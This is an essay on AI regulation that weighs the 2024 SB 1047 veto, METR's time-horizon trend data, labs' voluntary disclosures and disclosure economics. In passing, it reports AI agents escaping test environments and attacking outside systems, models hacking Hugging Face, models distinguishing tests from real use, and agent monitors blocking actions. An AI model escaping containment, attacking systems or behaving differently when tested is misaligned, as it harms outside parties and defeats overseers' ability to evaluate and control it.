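# Missing evidence about where AI is heading: a reason to delay regulation or to require disclosure?

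## The 2024 veto and the question it raised

Governments that want to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much they need to know first. On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. One of his reasons was that the bill was not based on measurements of where the technology was heading. Critics replied that AI companies hold much of the missing information, and that the first rules should require them to disclose it.

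The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract, whereas older AI programs did a single job, such as filtering spam. Companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, or labs. To train a model, a developer runs a huge number of examples through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

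A lawmaker who wants to single out these models needs a test that a company can apply before the model exists. Lawmakers usually choose training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A computing cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach the higher figure.

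Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explained in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that compute is a practical measure because engineers have fairly authoritative ways to count it, developers can estimate it in advance, and data centre operators can check it. But compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and newer models gain much of their skill from extra computation when they are used, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues advised against using compute alone and thought it might work best as a first filter that is easy to apply.

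### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and both houses passed it in late August 2024. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The bill also covered companies that retrained someone else's covered model, if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

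CBS News reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill* that no model had yet crossed the $100 million threshold, although some experts thought one might within a year. Nobody could have observed harm from a covered model, so supporters of the bill had to argue from projections based on smaller models.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the bill counted only marginal risk, the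 risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harms. The developer had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for the company's own work.

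Further duties would have applied for as long as the model stayed in use. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior officer would have signed an annual statement on the harms the model might cause, and the developer would have had to report each safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

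Only part of the bill was substantive regulation, meaning rules that limit what developers may do with their systems. One such rule barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Most of the other duties were process regulation, which required developers to write down their plans, run tests, keep the results, let in an auditor and report what went wrong. Newsom would soon fault the bill for a shortage of evidence, although it contained many provisions for producing evidence.

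### The veto message

Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill sorted models by cost and computation rather than by the risk each system posed. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model doing trivial work, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

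Setting the bill's threshold by measured risk instead of size would answer both the objection that it was too narrow and the objection that it was too broad. But that threshold would come too late to govern training. A developer can estimate compute before training, as Bommasani and colleagues later pointed out, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists, and nobody learns the effects on the public until after release. Someone would also have to measure the risk, which requires access to models that the developers hold.

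Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he called for safety protocols, guardrails and severe consequences for bad actors. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only law might well be warranted. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

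Newsom did not define the phrase. Read plainly, it means measurements over time that show how abilities and risks are changing and are good enough to support a projection. On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that he had asked experts to help with guardrails based on such an analysis. It named the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Neither the veto message nor the announcement specified which measurements would count, how long a period they had to cover, or what result would justify a law. This omission is serious because, without a stated standard for enough evidence, no particular finding can meet the demand for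 it.

Newsom also applied this demand selectively. In the preceding 30 days he had signed 17 other AI bills, on matters such as deepfakes and watermarks, and he described more than a dozen of them as regulating specific, known risks. He asked for evidence of AI's trajectory only for the one bill about catastrophes that had not happened yet. There is a case for treating that bill differently, since a harm already on record needs no forecast, but it meant that the bill with the largest stakes faced the hardest test.

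Some of Newsom's critics doubted that evidence was the real issue. Roll Call, in *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), listed Google, Mozilla and eight Democrats from the state's congressional delegation among the bill's opponents. Newsom himself had told a software conference that month that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry". Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, compared his decision to commission a report to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They may be right about the politics, but Newsom's argument about evidence still needs an answer, because it could be sound even if his motives were poor.

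Wiener responded the day the veto became known. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. He noted that the companies acknowledged real and rapidly growing risks. He called their voluntary commitments admirable but unenforceable, and said the veto left the companies under no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He also complained that the governor's office had not shared its criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

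Newsom had asked for data about a trend, and Wiener replied by citing the standing of the bill's supporters. These did include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers. Their expert judgment is evidence of a kind, but it is not the trend data Newsom had asked for. Wiener could have given a better answer by pointing to the bill's testing, audit and reporting duties, which would have supplied some of the measurements Newsom wanted.

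### The evidence dilemma

The same problem affects AI policy more widely. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 edition calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while researchers need time to gather and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The 2025 edition warned more strongly about delay, saying that a sudden leap in abilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

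AI is advancing much faster than governments can pass major laws. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some coding jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from jobs that take a human less than ten minutes a year earlier. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

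They also explained why evidence comes slowly. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, and models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. Developers also have incentives to withhold important information. Waiting may help with the scientific difficulties as methods improve, but it does not change those incentives.

### Two readings of missing evidence

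People who accept all of this still draw opposite conclusions. Some want to wait for the evidence before regulating. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who disagree, collected examples of this view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The investor Martin Casado objected that discussion of AI's marginal risks still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. Seventeen researchers wanted risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. People who favor waiting worry that lawmakers will adopt a rule before they know enough to aim it well. Such a rule may target the wrong thing, be hard to change, or do more harm than good. Newsom's complaint about size illustrates the first problem, because if compute is a poor marker of danger, SB 1047 would have had the state watching the wrong models.

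Others argue for rules that produce the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell called it counterproductive to postpone rules that enable transparency and accountability on the grounds that they are "not evidence-based". On this view, the natural first step is information-gathering regulation, which requires companies to test, document and report so that the government or the public learns what it does not know. Legislators need much less knowledge to justify such a requirement than to justify a ban. They need only good reason to think that the missing information matters and that the company has some of it.

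The two camps are closer than the fight over SB 1047 made them look. Someone who opposes a ban on release because evidence is lacking can, for the same reason, want developers to disclose their test results. SB 1047 combined the ban with reporting requirements, so the veto blocked both. The camps still disagree about whether reporting rules can also be premature, by collecting the wrong numbers, wasting effort or offering false reassurance.

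Newsom's position is also circular. He asked legislators to show where AI was heading before they imposed rules on developers, but it is the developers who have the internal test results, the records of safeguards that failed and the knowledge of how their own staff use unreleased systems. If companies release this information only when a law requires it, legislators who wait for it before passing a law will never get it.

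Developers publish some results voluntarily, and universities and government institutes run their own tests. Bommasani and colleagues relied partly on companies' published reports when they concluded, nine months after the veto, that evidence for several severe risks had grown. But companies that publish voluntarily also choose what to leave out, so the strength of the case for requiring disclosure depends on how much of the evidence they keep private.

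The main events since have been these:

- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- **17 June 2025:** the California Governor's Office (2025) released the report he had asked the experts to write.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that relies on disclosure.
- **Summer 2026:** AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, as CalMatters recounted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).
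- **18 November 2026:** Newsom released proposals for compulsory independent testing and emergency shutdown orders, which Random Lengths News set out in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

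## What trajectory evidence is and who holds it

Trajectory evidence, which Newsom called for, consists of measurements of AI's capabilities and risks over time that can support a projection. To produce it, somebody has to measure the same quantity repeatedly, with a method steady enough that a new result reflects a change in the models and not in the test. The measurements have to cover the most capable models, because the law is about those models. The quantity also has to matter, because a legislator could learn nothing about cyberattacks from even a perfect series of chess ratings.

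People often offer other kinds of evidence in place of trajectory evidence. One is a record of past harms. For example, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions in passing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the startup Hugging Face. An incident proves that something can happen, but not how often it does, and the number of recorded incidents can rise because more people use AI or because companies report more.

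A single test score describes one model at one moment. In January 2026, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 320 minutes. That estimate shows a trend only when compared with the scores of earlier models.

A forecast is a claim about the future. In early 2026, the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* included a guess that the best score on METR's test would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. That guess was based on METR's series of measurements, but forecasts can also be based on intuition, so a legislator needs to see the measurements behind them.

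### The public trend data

METR's series is the best-known public attempt at trajectory evidence. Its staff collect tasks, most of them in software engineering and AI research, and time skilled people doing them. They then give each model the same tasks and record how often it succeeds. Models do better on tasks that people finish quickly, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

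p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length *t* at which it succeeds half the time. Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. If *b* is 1, the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time is a quarter of *h*.

The hours are how long the work would take a person. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish that work in minutes, and may still fail at some jobs that take a person ten minutes.

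METR published its first version in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since picked up. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the earlier rate.

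That update's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails, and METR has been running short of them. In January it had 31 tasks it expected to take people eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 to 12 hours. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was 5 to 66 hours.

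With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected older models less. Adding harder tasks would help but is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

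Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks lowered the scores of old models and raised those of new ones. A legislator can therefore rely on METR's finding that growth is fast, but should hesitate to write a law that takes effect when a model reaches, say, a 24-hour horizon.

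Critics also question how well the series reflects work outside the test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as dealing with other people and facing the consequences of mistakes. A computer scores every task in the original set, which favours work with a clear right answer, the kind developers can most easily train models to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

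METR's November update included some of those tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make it risky to treat 27 hours as a measure of general ability, though they don't refute the software trend.

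The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic doubt about any such graph. It argues that test scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small rise in score may bring a huge gain in practical ability or almost none. METR's use of human time gives its scale a meaning that a percentage score lacks, but going from 10 minutes to 20 may still be a quite different achievement from going from 10 hours to 20.

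The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks their cybersecurity abilities over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025. These results measure the ability to hack rather than the rate of attacks, but they bear more directly on the harms SB 1047 named, such as harm to critical infrastructure, than general coding scores do.

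Forecasters already use METR's data. The forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with roughly five for the previous leader, and the forecaster concluded that 24 hours had been too low. The November figure was 27 hours, close to the original median, although METR had changed the tasks by then. A longer series of measurements helps people avoid the mistake of abandoning a forecast because of one surprising model.

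When Newsom issued his veto in September 2024, he could fairly say that nobody had shown him a series like METR's, which appeared six months later. But the series went back to 2019, and METR built it by testing models that outsiders could use. Some of the evidence was missing in 2024 because nobody had done the work, which weakens the claim that companies were withholding all of it.

By late 2026, the evidence about AI abilities is good for software tasks with checkable answers, useful for hacking, and thin for work that needs judgment. The public has much less evidence that tracks over time how well safeguards hold or how closely developers supervise their own systems. A law about risk depends on safeguards and supervision as well as on ability.

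### What outsiders cannot see

Unless a lab tells them, outsiders do not know:

- how its unreleased models perform;
- how much of its research AI carries out;
- how it divides its computing power;
- how often a model nearly causes an accident;
- which safety tests its models failed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models. Labs' internal models can be well ahead of these, and staff may use them months before release. Measurements of public models can therefore lag behind what labs are using internally. Some newer laws require developers to report on this internal deployment.

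In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, access that outsiders rarely get, Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of AI. If it is, progress will be faster than past trends suggest, because each generation of models helps to build the next one sooner.

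Anthropic combines many test scores into a single index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's heavy use of AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026.

Unreleased models affected that result. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Anyone outside the company could therefore reasonably have reached the wrong conclusion.

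Readers of METR's assessment also cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted this evidence. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included an analysis of what might slow progress, which is crucial for any projection.

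They also matter to a dispute about what caused the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Readers can't settle the dispute because the underlying data was removed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi described prominent forecasters revising their dates in response to the report, so public forecasts now rest partly on evidence that the public cannot check.

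Internal data can also make AI look less capable than public tests do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI on AI's performance in their own research to calculate how long a task models could complete 80 percent of the time. The result was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for faulty tools and badly specified tasks. Projections from public tests implied tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

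Part of that gap comes from how people estimate the time a task takes. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers on whom METR's figures are based, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside a lab. The rest may reflect how messy real work is. Naam's comparison also gives people who expect slow progress a good reason to want disclosure, because the labs' records should help to prove their case if they are right.

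### What companies have volunteered

Anthropic published its own figures on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Attention focused on an estimate that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explained that, for the estimate, Anthropic counted work as "led" by Claude if it was at AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

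The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described how Anthropic made the estimate. The company sampled its internal records from July, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 research and development tasks. It sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

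Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the company acknowledged the risk of doing this and the lack of a standard method. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, which leaves about two thirds of the work just one level below "led". A modest improvement in Claude could therefore move much of that work up to "led" and sharply raise the headline figure, even if the pace of research barely changed. The estimate is a useful start to a series, provided that Anthropic repeats it in the same way and outsiders can check the grading.

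In its November update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI instead estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks by themselves. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The average covers wide differences between tasks. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

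These are monthly measurements of the same quantity inside a frontier lab, so they come close to what Newsom requested. But they can't be compared with Anthropic's, because a success rate on tasks given to AI and a share of all research led by AI could move in different directions. Nobody outside the labs can convert one into the other.

There is less information on compute. Anthropic reported that in one week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For the part used by AI itself, the share was about 12 percent. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* noted that the company called these figures conservative, because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. That choice is fair, but one week of data can't show whether the share is rising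 or falling.

Near misses are harder still to judge from outside. Anthropic said that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. Some of the blocked actions may have been attempts to do serious damage, and others harmless commands that the monitor misclassified. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at roughly 50 of them. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September and promised to publish more regularly. Readers can't calculate a rate from those six reports without knowing how many cases OpenAI considered.

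Developers can also leave out failed tests. If a developer tested a safeguard ten times, fixed it after each failure, and published only the eleventh result, that result would be true, but readers would not know how hard the safeguard was to get right. Companies also interpret borderline results themselves. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could take a different view only because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the report and other unpublished data.

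A broader measure suggests that voluntary disclosure can decline. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't reflect changes in behaviour alone. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. A company can also score highly without providing trajectory evidence, because it can document one model thoroughly without showing a trend.

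### Why silence does not force disclosure

Economists have a well-known argument that sellers can be expected to disclose information without being required to. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers who understand a seller's motives will treat silence as bad news, so sellers with anything better than the worst news have a reason to disclose it.

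In a simple example, five labs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test. Each lab can prove its score or stay silent, and customers value a silent lab at the average of all the silent ones. If nobody discloses, that average is 3, so the labs with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 2, so the lab with 3 publishes. The average falls to 1.5, so the lab with 2 publishes. Only the lab with 1 has no reason to publish, and customers can infer its score because it is the only one still silent. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for frontier AI, a disclosure law would add little.

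It depends on several conditions, the first being that disclosure doesn't harm the lab. Suppose publishing a score sets a lab back the equivalent of 1.25 points because rivals learn from the details. The lab with 5 still publishes, and so does the lab with 4, since its net 2.75 beats the average of 2.5 among those still silent. The lab with 3 would end up with 1.75 if it published and gets 2 if it doesn't, so three of the five labs stay silent. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions. The loss may be real, and the public may even share in it if the details would speed up a race, but it means that readers can no longer infer from a lab's silence that it has the worst score.

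Customers must also know that the lab has the information. If there are five more labs that never ran the test, customers can't tell them from labs that are hiding a result. If the untested models would have the same spread of scores, the labs with 3, 4 and 5 still publish, but the silent group now has an average value of about 2.6, so the labs with 1 and 2 do better by staying silent. Frontier AI fits this case well, since outsiders often don't know which internal tests a developer has run.

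The theory also requires the audience to draw the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested the theory in laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Players with bad results often withheld them, and the players who had to guess the results were not suspicious enough of the silence. Customers who choose an AI model for its coding ability have even less reason to study what its developer left out.

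In frontier AI, the most serious problem is that the people who could punish a lab for withholding evidence are often not the people at risk. Catastrophic harm would fall largely on people who aren't the lab's customers, so a customer may lose little by buying from a secretive lab. Evidence that AI leads a high share of a lab's research may also please investors but alarm regulators, in which case there is no single result that every lab wants to prove.

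Some unravelling has still happened. OpenAI published its first internal figures on 6 September 2026, and Anthropic followed eleven days later. Google then released figures similar to OpenAI's, but for only one period, and Naam criticised Anthropic for falling behind. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI later published how its models' ability to predict text in early training had improved over time, and urged others to do the same. Reputation clearly has some effect, but each company still decides what to measure and when to stop. OpenAI itself says that labs should be required to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating AI research, which suggests that it doesn't expect peer pressure to be enough.

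### The incentive not to write dangers down

Liability law can discourage companies from creating this evidence, so we can't simply assume, as we have so far, that it exists and that companies choose whether to share it. The classic American example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. A Ford Pinto had stalled on a freeway, and another car struck it from behind. The Pinto burst into flames, killing the driver and severely burning Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger.

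Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable, which helped to prove that the company knew of the danger. Grimshaw's lawyers also presented evidence that Ford could have fixed it cheaply. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount on the ground that Ford had consciously disregarded public safety.

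A company's lawyers can conclude from the case that if the company tests for a danger, records it and releases the product anyway, it may face punitive damages that it would escape if it didn't know about the danger. Lawyers therefore often tell staff to avoid speculation and loaded words in writing, and to send sensitive questions to counsel, whose advice is usually confidential.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He also found that Google had trained its employees not to create damaging evidence and had let internal chats be deleted when it should have kept them. The ruling shows that a frontier AI developer can shape its internal records with litigation in mind, though the case concerned competition and doesn't show that Google's AI researchers avoid recording safety problems.

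The law gives companies reasons to test for dangers as well as reasons to stay ignorant of them. A court can find a company negligent for failing to run an obvious test, and good records can help a careful company defend itself. The incentive to stay ignorant is probably strongest for novel dangers, where no standard test exists and nobody could easily blame a developer for not looking. Many catastrophic risks from AI are of this kind. A law that only required companies to hand over existing documents would miss any evidence they had decided not to create, and it could give them another reason not to create it.

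## The argument for waiting

People who want governments to hold off on regulating AI until the evidence is better rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Rules on AI are costly and hard to undo.
2. Lawmakers who write rules without good evidence will probably aim them badly.
3. The evidence will improve with time.
4. Until then, the harm from AI will be tolerable, or existing law can deal with it.
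5. Therefore, lawmakers should wait.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, if the evidence won't improve, waiting gains nothing, and if lawmakers can easily repeal a rule, a badly aimed one does limited damage.

### Who defends the premises

Much of the argument that the rules were badly aimed came from Newsom's own party. On 7 August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener a letter about the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). SB 1047 relied on guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, had not yet written. No standard tests could confirm whether a model might cause a critical harm, although the bill's liability rules depended on that question. Lofgren called these rules "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science".

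Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom. According to Roll Call, they argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI's risks were still in their infancy, and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as deepfakes. Lofgren also expected that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. Anyone can download and modify these models, and many smaller companies depend on them.

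Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argued that existing law can cope with AI and that lawmakers should depart from it only once they understand AI's marginal risks. He wrote that new computer systems already fall under policies governments have developed over decades, and that earlier fears about AI had mostly not come true. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much more powerful models had since been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. Others had feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen a single meaningful example.

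Casado cites a group of academic experts in support, but he defines marginal risk more narrowly than they do. He means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) mean any additional risk compared with existing technologies such as search engines. If a model enabled ten times as many people to carry out a familiar kind of cyberattack, the academics would count that as a large marginal risk, but Casado might not count it at all, because the kind of attack isn't new. A lawmaker who used his definition could delay regulation despite a great deal of harm.

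The seventeen academics were also more worried about the near future. They wanted strong evidence of risk before policymakers adopted "highly committal policy", because major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. But they expected significantly more powerful and risky models soon, and they wanted society to have early-warning systems as soon as possible. They didn't define "highly committal", but the phrase most naturally covers bans and licences, which can do serious harm if they are mistaken. It doesn't seem to cover reporting duties, since they wrote that transparency requirements would help people analyse the risks.

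They also proposed a blueprint that would match policy responses to possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular ability. The newsletter Transformer compared this to if-then commitments, which are promises or rules set in advance that require specified protections if a model shows a specified capability. The blueprint would specify what evidence would end the wait, which Newsom's veto message did not do.

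### Why expert forecasts don't settle it

When nobody has observed a catastrophe, lawmakers may turn to experts' estimates of its probability. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers. Nobody has seen a huge asteroid hit, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have counted many small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have no similar past cases and no reliable model, so they must rely on personal judgment.

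Those judgments vary widely. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events, was 0.38 percent.

If those figures were the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, a rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $30 billion by the AI experts' forecast and $3.8 billion by the superforecasters'. If the rule cost $10 billion, whether to adopt it would depend on which group a lawmaker believed. If it cost $100 million, it would be worth adopting on either forecast. Unreliable forecasts are therefore a much better objection to expensive rules than to cheap ones.

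The forecasters' track records can't show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Telling from their results which was better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and a trillion under another. So no realistic track record could show that someone who says 1 percent should have said one in a million.

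A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Their position rests on the principle that a liberal state must justify limits on freedom to people who reasonably disagree, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the limits. Many people accept that principle, but someone may equally think the state owes a justification to those it leaves exposed to a catastrophe, and more data about AI would not resolve that disagreement.

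A disaster can also be foreseeable without a precedent. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave the example of Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt for the first time in over a century. That example is weaker because the geologists could study deposits from the volcano's earlier eruptions. The group's other example is closer to AI. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI had intelligence that terrorists were training for attacks with aircraft, although nobody had deliberately flown a plane into a skyscraper before. People remember that warning because it came true, and they forget many false ones. Still, the example shows that evidence about means and intentions can justify action without statistics on past disasters. Tests of what AI models can do are evidence of this kind.

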